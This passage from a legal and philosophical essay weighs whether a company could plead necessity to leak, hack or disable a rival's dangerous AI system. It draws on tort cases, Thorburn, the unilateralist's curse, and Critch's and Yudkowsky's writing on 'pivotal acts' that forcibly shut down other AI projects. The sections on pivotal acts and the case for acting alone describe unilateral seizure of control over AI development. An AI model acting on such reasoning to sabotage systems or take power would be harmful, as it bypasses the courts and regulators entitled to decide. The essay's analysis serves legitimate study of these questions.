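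Trying the gentler method first would help BrickerBot's programmer with a necessity defense, but little else in his conduct would. Loeb (2017) connects BrickerBot with an incident in India that left thousands of people without internet access for an extended period. According to Slashdot's *Author of BrickerBot Malware Retires, Says He Bricked 10 Million IoT Devices*, when he retired he published a list of service outages he had caused, along with his source code, which other criminals could then use. Because he hid his identity, the device owners had nobody to sue.

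In 2021, the FBI also entered private computers without asking their owners. Hackers had exploited flaws in Microsoft's email software to plant malicious code on thousands of servers. Microsoft and the government published tools and warnings in March, but hundreds of American servers still had the code at the end of the month. The Justice Department (2021) announced in April that the FBI had deleted the code with a court's authorization. Agents sent a command designed to remove only that code. They did not repair the flaws or look for anything else the hackers had left behind. Afterwards, the FBI tried to notify every owner.

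A could copy much of this by disabling only B's dangerous system, preserving a copy for investigators and telling B immediately what it had done. But A cannot authorize itself. The FBI had to satisfy a judge who had no stake in the operation. Janit0r decided alone which devices were too dangerous to leave running, and A would be making that kind of decision about a competitor's system.

It is less clear that A could ask the FBI to do the job instead. The agents deleted code that criminals had planted and no owner had a reason to keep. But B built its system and wants to sell it, and it is not obvious what law would let a judge order its removal. If no official has that power, A can more easily say that it had no legal alternative. But a court might wonder why a private company should have a power that Congress has not given to the FBI.

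### Whether lawmakers have chosen to tolerate the risk

Prosecutors could look for a second legislative choice in laws about AI, which concern the danger itself, whereas the hacking statute concerns the means A would use.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, but not to get permission before releasing a system. New York and Illinois have also passed laws, although New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 1, 2027. At the federal level, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors at the end of September 2026 (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*).

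B's lawyers would say that lawmakers have considered the danger and decided to tolerate it. California's legislators defined catastrophic risk in their statute and still chose to require disclosure rather than licensing. If B has published its plan and filed its reports, it has done what the legislators asked. Justice Hill made this kind of argument about nuclear power in the Vermont Yankee case. Federal officials accepted a promise when they could have asked Congress for binding rules.

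A would answer that a duty to report a danger does not include permission to unleash it. Lawmakers presumably want reports so that somebody can act on them, and nothing in California's statute resembles Congress's finding that marijuana had no accepted medical use. The accord is poor evidence of a legislative choice because it was made by a president and six companies rather than a legislature. State laws are also weak evidence of what Congress intended when it banned hacking. California's approval of medical marijuana did not help the Oakland cooperative against a federal statute, so California's approach to AI should not count against A on a federal charge. That approach would matter more if California prosecuted A under its own laws.

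For act 3, A has the better argument on this point, provided it relies on a specific flaw in B's system that regulators did not know about. It is hard to believe that any legislature meant to permit the release of a system that would kill everyone. A would still have to overcome the hacking statute and the doubt about whether federal courts can recognize necessity at all.

Act 4 is different because A objects to companies building advanced AI at all. These lawmakers may have left other questions open, but they decided to let companies build it under certain conditions, so A would be replacing their rule with its own.

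California's legislature made a more detailed choice about the issues in Act 1. Its statute lets developers redact trade secrets from the safety documents they publish, and protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. B could argue that the legislature has therefore decided how much of B's evidence the public should see and who may take the rest to officials. A's best reply is that the legislature was writing rules for ordinary disclosure and for employees who fear being fired, and had no reason to consider a competitor that finds the evidence thirty days before a release.

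## Whether a private actor may make the judgment

Suppose the hiker reaches a ranger by phone, and he tells her to stay out of the cabin because the storm will soon pass. She thinks he is wrong and breaks in anyway. The storm lasts two days. If the necessity defense depends only on the balance of harms, she has a defense, because she would have frozen if she had obeyed. If it also depends on who was entitled to decide, the ranger's answer may count against her even though he was mistaken. A faces the same problem if it shows its evidence to a regulator who sees no reason to stop B.

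### Two views of the defense

On one view, anybody may break the law to prevent a greater harm, and a court checks afterwards whether the harm prevented was greater than the harm caused. *Justifications, Powers, and Authority* (Thorburn 2008) attributes this view to Paul Robinson, and a variant to Fletcher and John Gardner, who add that the actor must have acted for the right reason. In both versions, it doesn't matter what position the actor holds.

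Malcolm Thorburn, a law professor, thinks that breaking a criminal prohibition is justified only once the person with the legal power to decide has decided that it is. A prison officer who starts punishing an offender before the court has passed sentence is a vigilante, even if the court later orders the same punishment. Similarly, the police generally may not search a house without a warrant, even if a judge would have granted one.

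The person entitled to make the judgment is usually an official, or somebody responsible for the people affected, such as a parent or a ship's captain. Ordinary citizens have the power only when they cannot reach an official. Thorburn calls them "public officials pro tempore," meaning for the time being, and ranks them below the police constable. If there is time, a constable must ask a judge for a warrant, and a citizen must leave the decision to a constable. Thorburn thinks this is the real point of the imminence requirement. One of his examples is an Indiana teenager who said he took a handgun to school because a gang had threatened him. The court refused him a necessity defense because he could have gone to his parents or the police, or asked to stay away from school.

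Thorburn argues on moral grounds that anyone who pleads necessity has made a decision about someone else's body or property that, in a free society, would normally be that other person's to make. He argues that such a decision is easier to accept if the person making it acts for the public. He also cites the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone, who treated killing as justified only when it served one of the state's own purposes, such as preventing a murder.

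Thorburn admits that his conclusion is highly unorthodox. It is hardest to believe about self-defense, because a woman who fights off a murderer does not seem to be using the police's authority, and most people think she would have the same right if there were no police. The conclusion is more plausible for necessity, where the cabin's owner has attacked nobody and someone has to decide that he must bear a loss.

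The philosopher Arthur Ripstein is stricter. Marshall's *Life or Death on a Plank* sets out and criticizes Ripstein's defense of Kant's view that the man on the plank did wrong but a court may not punish him, because no penalty is both worse and more certain than drowning. Ripstein says the same about the hiker. In his view, she wrongs the cabin's owner, because a right to use the cabin would make the owner's control of his property depend on what other people happened to need. Marshall replies that no one's life is independent of other people's needs in that way, and sees no reason to deny that the hiker is justified.

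Marshall is more convincing about the hiker, but Ripstein's argument about threats implies that A could escape punishment only if it were almost sure of its forecast. The threat of prison gives A's directors no reason to hold back if they are certain to die within the month, but it does give them a reason if they think there is a 2 percent chance of dying, because prison is then far more certain than the catastrophe. Ripstein also distinguishes acting for another person's sake from acting on her behalf. A parent who breaks the law to save his child acts on the child's behalf because he has a duty to her. A would be acting only for humanity's sake, because humanity has not put A in charge.

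### A company that has time to call

Suppose A takes its evidence to a regulator on the first day, and the regulator declines to act. On the balance-of-harms view, the refusal strengthens A's defense by showing that A tried a legal alternative and failed. On Thorburn's view, it weakens the defense because someone with more authority has already decided, and A is like the prison officer who disagrees with the judge.

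An official's silence is different because the official has not decided anything. Thorburn notes that courts dealing with battered women have had to consider when people can count on the police. If A pressed its case for thirty days and heard nothing, it could argue that no official was available and that the power to decide had passed to A.

But A would then have at most an official's power. Thorburn says that citizens' powers are consistently narrower than those of the police. If an FBI agent could not lawfully wipe B's servers without a court order, a company standing in for the agent could not do it either. Thorburn also holds these temporary officials to standards similar to those for real officials. An official who owned a large stake in B's main competitor should not decide whether to destroy B's system, so A, which is that competitor, should not decide either.

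Thorburn is more generous to anyone who does have the power to decide. He thinks a court should check only for flaws in how the actor reached the decision, without making the decision again. If A was entitled to decide and did so reasonably, A would keep the defense even if B's system later proved harmless. B would then lose $10 billion because of an error that no court had fully examined, which is a good reason to be strict about who gets the power.

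The hiker with the mistaken ranger is a difficult case for Thorburn, since few people would want to convict her. He could answer that a ranger who is miles away and cannot see the storm is in no position to decide. That answer would not help A much, because a regulator who has A's evidence, the power to demand B's test results, and a month to study both is in a better position to decide than A, which has never had full access to B's system.

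### The interrogators' directives

In 1999, Israel's highest court considered whether people can rely on the necessity defense when planning ahead. Interrogators in the General Security Service, which fights terrorism, followed directives approved by a committee of ministers. With permission from senior officers, they could shake a suspect violently, or tie him to a low, tilted chair with a sack over his head while loud music played. One suspect had died after interrogators shook him. Two human rights groups and several detainees challenged these methods.

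The government relied on the "ticking bomb" case, in which a suspect knows where a bomb is and many people will die unless he talks. It argued that an interrogator who uses force in that situation has a necessity defense and so commits no crime, and that his superiors should therefore be free to tell him beforehand when he may use force.

In *Public Committee Against Torture v. Israel* (1999), the Supreme Court of Israel held that the possibility of escaping punishment under the necessity defense does not give interrogators authority to use force. President Aharon Barak assumed that an interrogator might have the defense at his own trial, even if a bomb was not due to explode for several weeks, provided that the explosion was certain and nothing else could prevent it. However, he described necessity as "an improvised reaction to an unpredictable event," which cannot support general rules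 for the future. If the state wanted its interrogators to use force, the legislature would have to debate the question and pass a law.

All nine judges agreed that the directives were illegal. Justice Yaakov Kedmi, the judge most sympathetic to the government, proposed suspending the judgment for a year so that the state would not be left helpless in real ticking-bomb cases. Interrogators could have continued to use exceptional methods in those cases, but even Kedmi would have required explicit authorization from the attorney general, who was outside the security service.

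Barak weakened his own distinction by also saying that the attorney general could issue guidelines on when interrogators who claim necessity will not stand trial. Such guidelines would give interrogators something close to permission in advance, though they would not make the act lawful.

The ruling does not apply directly to A, because interrogators are officials who need legal authority to use force on a suspect, whereas a company may do anything the law does not forbid. Barak also said an interrogator who exceeds his authority may still plead necessity, so the ruling does not mean that anyone who plans ahead automatically loses the defense. His account of the defense's purpose is more general, and it fits act 4 badly.

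### Planning an exception

Harel and Sharon (2011), in *'Necessity knows no law'*, defend a similar distinction in moral philosophy, discussing torture to prevent a catastrophe and the shooting down of a hijacked plane. They reject both the view that only consequences matter and the usual kind of threshold deontology, on which rights give way once enough people are in danger. In their view, the most pernicious thing about such acts is doing them on principle, rather than the violation of a moral rule. They argue that people who face an extreme case should judge that case alone, without following any rule that permits the act. In *What is really wrong with torture?*, they likewise argue that no rule or principle can authorize torture, although they allow that it may sometimes be the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

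There is a practical difference between a person who does something terrible once and a person who is prepared to do it whenever certain conditions are met. The second person has stopped treating it as an exception, and others have reason to fear her before any emergency arises. One could object that every judgment commits a person to a rule, because if A has good reasons to attack B today, it has the same reasons to attack the next company in B's position, whether or not anyone writes them down. The practical difference remains even if that is true.

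Suppose A's founders plan act 4 five years in advance. They list the clusters they will disable, hire people to write the software, and fix the level of AI capability at which they will use it. They are not improvising, and they cannot call the event unpredictable, because predicting it led them to found the company. They have written directives for themselves, much as the ministers did for the interrogators, but they are not a government. They could have asked a legislature to approve the plan during those five years. If they did not ask because they expected lawmakers to refuse, they knew that the people with the authority to decide would probably have decided against them.

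The founders might object that this rewards people for being unprepared, since a company that improvises an intrusion overnight is more likely to cut off a hospital than one that has studied the network for months. The objection is serious, and it shows that the law should not punish preparation as such. People can prepare for an emergency without wanting one, as lifeboat crews do. But the founders can work out how to disable a dangerous system safely, then offer the method to the government and let it decide whether to act.

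Act 3 falls between the two cases. A learned of a particular system due for release in thirty days, and its plan covers only that system. Act 3 would look more like act 4 if the board adopted a standing policy of disabling any competitor's model that failed A's own safety tests.

### The unilateralist's curse

A court has reason to care how many other people could have made the decision, even if it does not care who made it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine scientists who accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon everyone knows. He may be no more careless than his colleagues, but when a group of honest people judge the same question with some error, the one who acts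 tends to be the one who most overestimates the benefit.

This is the unilateralist's curse. When several actors can each take a step alone, the chance that someone takes it by mistake grows with their number. Suppose that attacking B would do more harm than good, and that each of *n* developers has an independent 10 percent chance of judging otherwise. The chance that all of them hold back is 0.9 multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance that at least one attacks is

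1 − 0.9ⁿ.

If each developer independently gets the question right nine times out of ten, the chance that at least one gets it wrong is 41 percent with five developers and 65 percent with ten.

AI developers hire from the same universities and read the same papers, so their mistakes are probably not fully independent. If they always made the same mistakes, the chance of a wrongful attack would stay at 10 percent however many developers there were, but agreement among all ten would then mean very little.

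The three philosophers suggest several remedies. People in this position can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. If they cannot talk, each can take into account that whoever acts is probably the most optimistic, as a careful bidder at an auction takes into account that the winner has probably overestimated the prize's value. They can also defer to the group, for example by holding a vote or leaving the decision to an institution. The philosophers combine these remedies in a "principle of conformity," under which someone acting for the common good should reduce their willingness to act alone by enough to cancel the curse.

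An example shows how much the second remedy can matter. Suppose each of five developers would recognize a beneficial attack only 40 percent of the time and would wrongly approve a harmful one 10 percent of the time. A starts out thinking the attack is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful. Its own analysis favors attacking, which raises its confidence that the attack is beneficial to 80 percent. Then it learns that the other four independently studied the same question and decided against attacking. Its confidence should fall to about 44 percent, even if it can find no mistake in its own work.

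The others' inaction alone is a weak sign that they disagree with A, because they may well be holding back for fear of prison. But A can ask them what they think of the evidence without asking them to join an attack.

The main objection to deference is that it also blocks good acts. The table below uses the same figures for five developers to compare a rule that lets any one of them act alone with a rule that requires three to agree.

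| | Anyone may act alone | Three of five must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a harmful attack happens | 41% | 0.9% |
| Chance that a beneficial attack happens | 92% | 32% |

The majority rule prevents nearly all harmful attacks, but it also stops about two-thirds of the beneficial ones. Whether the rule is worth adopting depends on how common each kind of attack is and how much is at stake. If B's system really would kill everyone and an attack would prevent it, a 68 percent chance of doing nothing is terrible. The three philosophers concede that much of what people now regard as progress began with dissidents whom most of their contemporaries opposed. They also describe the reverse of the curse. If any one member of a group can veto a plan, the most pessimistic member decides, and the group does too little.

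The curse also affects act 1. Once A has published B's confidential evidence, nobody can take it back, just as nobody can take back the scientist's remark at the conference. If A instead gives the evidence to a few officials and outside experts, they can correct any mistake A has made before the public sees the evidence.

### What an intention to act alone does to others

The AI researcher Andrew Critch makes a different argument in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He criticizes people who want a laboratory to build safe AGI and then forcibly shut down every other AGI project. His examples of force include hacking into competitors' computers and destroying their data, which closely resembles acts 3 and 4.

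Critch argues that such a plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. Rivals and governments who learn of it have less reason to trust the laboratory and more reason to race it or arm themselves against it. The laboratory will also find it harder to hire, and its staff may distrust one another more as they get closer to having the power to act. He thinks the reasoning behind the plan is flawed too, because it assumes that outsiders will stay passive. A laboratory whose AI could shut down all its rivals could first show other people how dangerous the technology was, and they might then regulate it.

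A defender could not easily argue that the plan is harmless if it stays secret, because dozens of engineers would have to know about it, and a company that hid it from its own regulator would struggle to persuade a jury that it had looked for a legal alternative. Critch's hope that outsiders will respond is less certain, because it depends on governments acting quickly, and advocates of pivotal acts doubt that they can.

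Yudkowsky, the best-known of those advocates, had himself warned against this kind of reasoning in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), where he argues that people run on "corrupted hardware." Humans evolved in groups where those who gained power had more descendants, and a person seeks power more effectively if he sincerely believes he is doing it for the group. A young revolutionary sincerely thinks that the old chief is corrupt and that he would rule better. A person's feeling that he has a good reason to break the rules is therefore poor evidence that he has one.

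Yudkowsky concludes that someone who cares only about results should still follow a rule against seizing power, even when seizing it seems likely to benefit the tribe. He limits this to humans. He would not be alarmed if a well-designed AI judged that it should sacrifice one person to save five, because nobody would have built it with the same bias. That exception would not help A's directors, who are human and would make the decision even if an AI system carried it out.

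This argument is strongest when breaking the rule would also give the actor power or money. The hiker can still trust her own judgment about the blizzard, because she gains nothing from the cabin except her life. The argument affects A's four acts very differently. A loses its own model in act 2, so self-interest would make it too reluctant to act rather than too eager. The other three acts would benefit A. Act 1 embarrasses a competitor, act 3 cripples one, and act 4 leaves A as the only company in the world with large computing clusters, which would give it enormous power.

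### The case for acting alone

Yudkowsky argued in a 2022 essay that waiting is also a decision, and a fatal one if several careless groups will soon be able to build AGI. On that assumption, a mistaken attack would do great harm, but less than a mistaken failure to attack, which would lead to the loss of everything. He did not claim that developers are wise enough to decide for everybody.

Nate Soares, who worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supplied evidence for the claim that governments would not step in. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), he pointed out that governments had not agreed to ban research that deliberately makes viruses more dangerous, even after COVID-19 killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. He expected governments to find it much harder to coordinate on AI.

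This was a reasonable argument in 2022, but part of it is now out of date. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a dangerous model, although it would have to act much faster than usual to help within thirty days. Yudkowsky himself now argues for a treaty and against unlawful violence by individuals.

The unilateralist's curse also provides a better argument for intervention than either of them gave, because B is deciding alone too. If ten developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a deadly system to be safe, the chance that at least one releases such a system is 65 percent, so letting every company decide for itself is not a cautious policy.

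But that is an argument for a rule that binds every developer, including A. If A attacks on its own judgment, two companies have made private decisions instead of one, and neither has had to convince anybody else. A would have a much better claim if other developers, independent experts and at least some officials had examined its evidence and agreed that the danger was real. But an intrusion works best when the target does not expect it, and the more people A consults about act 3, the more likely B is to hear of it and move the system out of A's reach.

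## Who pays: private and public necessity in tort

After the storm, a criminal court acquits the hiker, and the cabin's owner sends her a bill for the door, the food and the furniture. Whether she owes it depends on tort law, which governs when one person must compensate another. Tort law recognizes two necessity privileges, and the difference between them could be $10 billion for A. Private necessity is a privilege to use or damage another's property to save oneself or a few others, with a duty to pay for the damage. Public necessity is a privilege to damage property to avert a public disaster, traditionally with no duty to pay.

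The privileges can also matter in criminal court, because section 3.10 of the Model Penal Code generally makes them a defense. Volokh raised that section in the argument over hacking back.

### The sloop and the steamship

According to Sylvester Ploof, he was sailing on Lake Champlain with his wife and two children in November 1904 when a violent storm struck. He tied his sloop to a dock on Henry Putnam's island, but Putnam's servant untied it, and the storm wrecked the sloop on the shore and injured the family. Putnam argued that he owed nothing even if this account was true. In *Ploof v. Putnam* (1908), the Supreme Court of Vermont held that necessity justified tying up at the dock, so Ploof could sue. Putnam also objected that Ploof had not ruled out mooring to a natural object, but the court left that question for trial. A jury found for Ploof, and the same court upheld the verdict in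 *Ploof v. Putnam* (1910).

A year after Ploof's accident, the steamship *Reynolds* had just finished unloading in Duluth, Minnesota, when the wind reached fifty miles an hour. The crew signaled for a tug, but none could come. They kept the ship tied up for more than a day, replacing each line as it broke or wore through, while the waves threw the hull against the dock. The dock's owners sued for $1,200, and a jury awarded them $500.

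In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation* (1910), the Supreme Court of Minnesota agreed that the crew had shown good judgment and that leaving the dock in the storm would have been highly imprudent. It still upheld the damages award, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the dock owner's expense. If the storm had thrown a disabled ship against the dock, the shipowner would have owed nothing. The court added that in *Ploof v. Putnam*, Ploof would have had to pay for any damage to Putnam's dock.

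Lawyers call private necessity an incomplete privilege because it permits the act but leaves the person who acts liable for the harm it does. The property owner may not resist the trespass or collect damages for the trespass alone. Cohan (2007), in *Private and Public Necessity and the Violation of Property Rights*, describes a Massachusetts girl who ran across a field to escape a dog and was attacked by the landowner's dog. A statute denied compensation to trespassers, but the court held that she could recover because she had a privilege to be there.

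*Ploof* may limit the ordinary freedom of B's security staff to disconnect A's engineer from B's computers. Putnam owned the dock, but he still had to leave the sloop tied to it. If A has a similar privilege, B could in theory owe A damages for disconnecting the engineer. The claim would seldom be worth much, because if the catastrophe follows, there will be no court to hear it, and if it does not, A has probably lost nothing by the disconnection.

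### The ferry and the burning city

In *Mouse's Case* (1608), which the Vermont court summarized in *Ploof*, a ferryman took forty-seven passengers on his barge from Gravesend toward London. A storm arose, and one passenger saved the barge by throwing another's casket overboard. The court held that he had acted lawfully and owed nothing. If the ferryman had overloaded the barge, the casket's owner could sue him, but if the storm alone caused the danger, everyone had to bear his own loss.

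This looks inconsistent with *Vincent*, where the shipowner paid. One difference is that the passenger was saving lives. Another is that the casket's owner was on the barge, so losing his casket helped to save him, whereas the dock owners gained nothing from the ship's survival. Maritime law has a fairer rule for goods thrown overboard, known as general average. As Cohan explains, it divides the loss among the owners of the ship and the cargo that the sacrifice saved.

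The leading American case on public necessity arose from a fire in San Francisco on December 24, 1849. John Geary, the city's alcalde, or chief magistrate, had Pascal Surocco's house and store blown up to stop the fire from spreading. Flames reached the site within minutes. Surocco and his fellow owners had been carrying out their goods and could have saved more if nobody had stopped them. They sued for $65,000 and won $7,500.

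The Supreme Court of California reversed the award in *Surocco v. Geary* (1853). The building would have burned anyway, and the court refused to make Geary pay even for the goods. It reasoned that people who feared having to pay would wait for the owners to empty a building, and by then it would be too late to destroy it. The court also held that the destruction was not a taking for public use, which would have required compensation under the state constitution.

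Cohan quotes a 1788 case in which the Lord Mayor of London is said to have refused to pull down forty wooden houses during the fire of 1666 because he feared the owners would sue him, and half the city burned. The story is a good reason to protect officials from personal liability, but it doesn't justify leaving the whole loss with the people whose houses they destroy. Geary's lawyers suggested that if anyone owed Surocco money, it was the neighbors whose property survived. The court hoped the legislature would address the issue.

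An owner may also be denied compensation even if his building might have survived. In *Dunbar v. Alcalde of San Francisco* (1850), which arose from the same fire, referees had found that the building's destruction was not inevitable. The court still held that the city was not liable, and it confirmed this in *Correas v. City of San Francisco* (1851).

### The Restatement's rules

Judges often follow the American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the case law that has no legal force of its own. Four of its sections, published in 1965, cover necessity.

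| Section | Property | Danger | Does the actor pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 | Land | Imminent public disaster | No |
| 262 | Goods | Public disaster | No |
| 197 | Land | Serious harm to a person or property | Yes |
| 263 | Goods | Serious harm to a person or property | Yes |

Destroying B's servers would fall under section 262 or 263, and entering the building that houses them under section 196 or 197. The act must also be reasonable. In one of the Restatement's examples, a railroad may flood a neighbor's land to save its embankment only if the neighbor would probably lose less than the railroad would otherwise, and the railroad must pay for the damage.

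Under section 197, the actor owes nothing if the owner's own negligence or other tortious conduct caused the danger. If section 263 has the same exception, A would not have to pay the $10 billion if B's tortious conduct caused the danger.

The American Law Institute has been replacing the 1965 rules in stages. Its third series on torts will supersede the second when complete, according to The ALI Adviser's *Restatement of the Law Intentional Torts to Persons Now Available*, but the volume announced there deals with harm to people. The planned contents of a fourth Restatement of property, listed in The ALI Adviser's *Property*, include chapters on trespass to land and damage to goods. The Institute's members approved sections on trespass to land in 2021 and other drafts through 2025. Its summaries of those drafts don't indicate a change in the necessity rules, but they are not detailed enough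 to rule one out.

German law is stricter than the Restatement about when a person may damage somebody else's property. Section 904 of the Civil Code, the rule for aggressive necessity, makes an owner put up with the damage only if the danger is present and the threatened harm is disproportionately greater than his loss. In the Restatement's railroad example, the neighbor's loss need only be smaller than the harm avoided. The German owner can claim compensation even after a public disaster, but section 904 does not specify who owes it. The prevailing German view is that the person who did the damage pays, while others would make whoever benefited pay. The person who did the damage would rather rely on section 228, the rule for defensive necessity, which requires him to pay only if he was at fault for the danger.

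### Why the shipowner had to pay

It is not obvious why a shipowner whose crew did everything right should owe anybody money.

One explanation is unjust enrichment. The shipowner saved a valuable ship by using up part of someone else's dock, and should not keep that benefit for free. The Minnesota court suggested something like this when it said that if the crew had taken an expensive cable from the dock to moor the ship, nobody would doubt that they owed the cable's owner its value. But the theory does not fit the amount of the award very well, because the jury awarded what the dock lost rather than what the shipowner gained. And if the *Reynolds* had sunk at its moorings after doing the same damage, the shipowner would have gained nothing, so on this theory it would apparently have owed nothing.

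A second explanation is that fairness requires whoever benefits from a decision to bear its cost, rather than pass it to a bystander who had no say. Liability also gives a captain the right incentive, because he will cast off if the dock is worth more than his ship. The fairness explanation does not fit public necessity, where everybody benefits and one owner pays. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court denied compensation to an oil company whose Manila terminal the Army had demolished before Japanese troops could capture it. Justices Douglas and Black dissented because they thought the public should bear the loss.

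Corrective justice, the idea that people should repair the losses they cause by infringing others' rights, explains the amount best. The dock owners kept their rights even though the crew was allowed to infringe them, so the shipowner owed them $500 whether or not the ship survived, a debt philosophers would call moral residue. Corrective justice usually applies to wrongs, though, and the crew had done nothing wrong. Someone who accepts Feinberg's view of the hiker can reply that infringing a right is enough to create a debt. But Geary also infringed Surocco's rights, so the rule for public necessity looks unfair under this theory too.

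Justice Lewis, dissenting in *Vincent*, thought the shipowner should pay nothing. He pointed out that on the majority's reasoning, the shipowner would not have been liable if the crew had used stronger lines from the start, so it was odd to charge the shipowner for replacing weak ones during the storm. He also thought that someone who builds a dock and contracts with ships accepts the risk of storm damage. The second argument is fairly strong, since a dock owner can raise fees to cover that damage. It would not help A, because B never agreed to let A into its computers.

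Graziano (2023), in *The Stewardship Model of Necessity*, objects to courts weighing one person's rights against another's, on the ground that life and property have no common measure. He prefers an older view, which he traces to Aristotle, that owners manage their property for the common good and may exclude others only as far as the common good allows. A might favor this theory because it weakens B's right to exclude. But a judge would have to decide whether wrecking B's system serves the common good, which seems no easier than weighing rights.

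### Whether A may call its act public

If B's system threatens everyone, the danger is public, which leads to a strange result. A owes B $10 billion if it breaks in to save only its own staff, but may owe nothing if it breaks in to save everyone.

A private company can probably invoke public necessity. Cohan explains that the privilege depends on the purpose of the act, not on who performs it. In *Newcomb v. Tisdale* (1881), for example, the Supreme Court of California held that a jury should have considered the defense of private people who cut a levee during a flood.

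The privilege also depends on the kind of danger. The Court of Appeals of Oregon (1995) limited it to action needed to avert an impending public disaster, and gave the Restatement's examples of fire, flood, earthquake and pestilence. An AI catastrophe could belong on that list, but A would face the same argument about imminence as in criminal court. A New York decision, *Barton-Barnes, Inc. v. State*, helps A more because it describes the defense as ordinarily requiring only that the property itself has become dangerous and that someone needs to intervene. If A is right about the system on B's servers, they fit that description better than Surocco's store did.

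A's dealings with officials would also matter. According to the Restatement's comments, a private person should ordinarily hold back once the authorities have taken charge, but may act if the right official is absent or unreasonably refuses. This is more favorable to A than Thorburn's theory, under which an official's refusal counts against A.

However, a court might find the refusal reasonable. Cohan describes *Protectus Alpha* (1984), in which firefighters had nearly put out a fire on a ship when a company, fearing an explosion, cast the ship away from its dock against the fire chief's orders. The drifting ship delayed the firefighters for hours, then exploded and killed someone. The court rejected the company's necessity defense and awarded punitive damages on top of the value of the ship. If the European Commission was already testing B's system when A attacked it, A's position would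 be similar.

B could also argue that it lost far more than Surocco did, because his building would have burned within minutes anyway. If the chance of catastrophe was 2 percent, B's servers would very probably have kept their value, whereas they would soon have been worthless if everyone was going to die within the month.

### Mistakes and injured people

Suppose investigators later establish that B's system was harmless. Under the Restatement, A keeps the privilege if it reasonably believed that the attack was necessary. An honest but unreasonable belief is not enough, unlike under section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code. If A made a reasonable mistake about public necessity, B would bear the whole $10 billion loss.

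New Jersey's judges took a stricter view in *American Print Works v. Lawrence* (1847). Any citizen could destroy a building to stop a fire, but he was liable for "an error of judgment as to the existence of the necessity." Only the officers named in a statute could make that judgment conclusively.

The English case *Cope v. Sharpe* (1912) falls between these positions. A gamekeeper lit a backfire to stop a heath fire, but other men put out the main fire without its help. A jury found that the backfire had been unnecessary but reasonable, and the appeal court held that he was not liable. Because the heath fire was real, this reasoning would protect A if B's system was deadly but B's engineers would have fixed it in time, but not if the danger had never existed.

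The New Jersey rule fits A's case best. A has thirty days to decide, far longer than the minutes a gamekeeper has when facing a fire. If A's mistake must cost either A or the other company $10 billion, A should bear the loss.

Neither privilege gives A much protection if it hurts someone, because the four sections concern land and goods. A comment to section 197 lets a person use reasonable force to get past an owner, although the drafters admitted that they had no direct authority for this. Cohan thinks the person would have to pay the owner's medical costs. Under another comment, entering land to save one's life is unreasonable if it exposes the people there to an equal or greater risk. If a hospital patient dies because act 3 cuts off her ventilator, her family could sue A, and a privilege to damage B's servers would not by itself be a defense.

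### Acting first and paying afterwards

The unfairness of public necessity suggests a compromise. The law could let A break in to prevent a public disaster but require A to pay B in full afterwards, as the shipowner had to in *Vincent*.

This works very well in the hiker's case, because she lives and the owner gets a new door. It would also do some good in A's case. B would recover its $10 billion even if A's mistake was reasonable, and A would have to believe its forecast strongly enough to spend that much on it. That might deter a company that only wanted an excuse to hurt a rival.

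Having to pay for the damage might not deter A from attacking B if A had enough to gain from B's collapse. Suppose the attack would cause $10 billion in damage and B's collapse would bring A $15 billion in new business. A could pay for the damage and still make $5 billion, even if it knew that B's system was harmless. The law could fix this by making A hand over its profits as well, though a court would have trouble working out which profits came from the attack.

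The proposal fails if A cannot pay. If A has only $1 billion, B loses the other $9 billion. A also has less reason to be careful, because it goes bankrupt whether it does $1 billion of damage or $10 billion. The Minnesota court said that a starving man who takes food should pay for it when he becomes able to, but a bankrupt company may never be able to pay.

A could be required to put up the money first. The federal hacking program announced in August 2026 already requires a bond or escrow from its contractors, though the minimum is only $1 million. A $10 billion bond would protect B, and it would add a useful check, because a bank would want to examine A's evidence before lending that much. But a company with little money could be right about the danger and still be barred from acting because no bank will lend to it. Its ability to borrow has no obvious connection to whether B's system is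 deadly.

Another possibility is to charge the people A saved, on the principle of general average. Divided among 8 billion people, $10 billion comes to $1.25 each, a low price if A is right. Governments would have to pay on everyone's behalf. A page on the University of British Columbia's wiki reports a similar suggestion, that individuals who act out of public necessity should owe nothing while public authorities should bear the cost of what they do. Extending this to A would let a private company spend $10 billion of public money on its own judgment, perhaps after the government had looked at the same evidence and refused to act.

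Some losses cannot be repaired. Money can help a dead patient's family, but it does not compensate the patient. If act 3 starts a war, no company could pay for the damage, and if the war kills everyone, nobody would be left to compensate. The duty to pay therefore discourages A from carelessly breaking B's servers but adds almost no deterrent against the worst mistakes A could make.

Payment would not remedy act 2, because A already owns the model and the offense is disobeying a judge. The proposal suits act 1 better, since B's trade secrets have a price, even if experts would disagree about what it is. For act 4, A would owe every rival for the clusters it disabled and for each further year it kept them disabled. If that came to $5 trillion, A would go bankrupt long before it finished paying, and its rivals would still be unable to use their computers.

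## Defendants who pleaded necessity to prevent catastrophe

Protesters have broken the law to prevent nuclear war, climate disaster and, more recently, human extinction from AI. Their trials are the closest thing to a test of A's defense. Some ended in acquittals, though often for reasons other than necessity.

### The chimney at Kingsnorth

In October 2007, Greenpeace activists climbed the chimney of the Kingsnorth coal-fired power station in Kent, England, and began painting a message to the prime minister, Gordon Brown. They had finished his first name when they received a court order to stop. Cleaning the chimney cost about £35,000, and prosecutors charged six people with criminal damage.

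The six relied on the Criminal Damage Act 1971 rather than necessity. The Act gives a person a "lawful excuse" if he damages property to protect other property. He need only honestly believe that the other property needs immediate protection and that what he is doing is reasonable. The activists argued that the station's emissions were damaging property around the world, and the NASA climate scientist James Hansen testified for them. In September 2008, the jury acquitted them by a majority.

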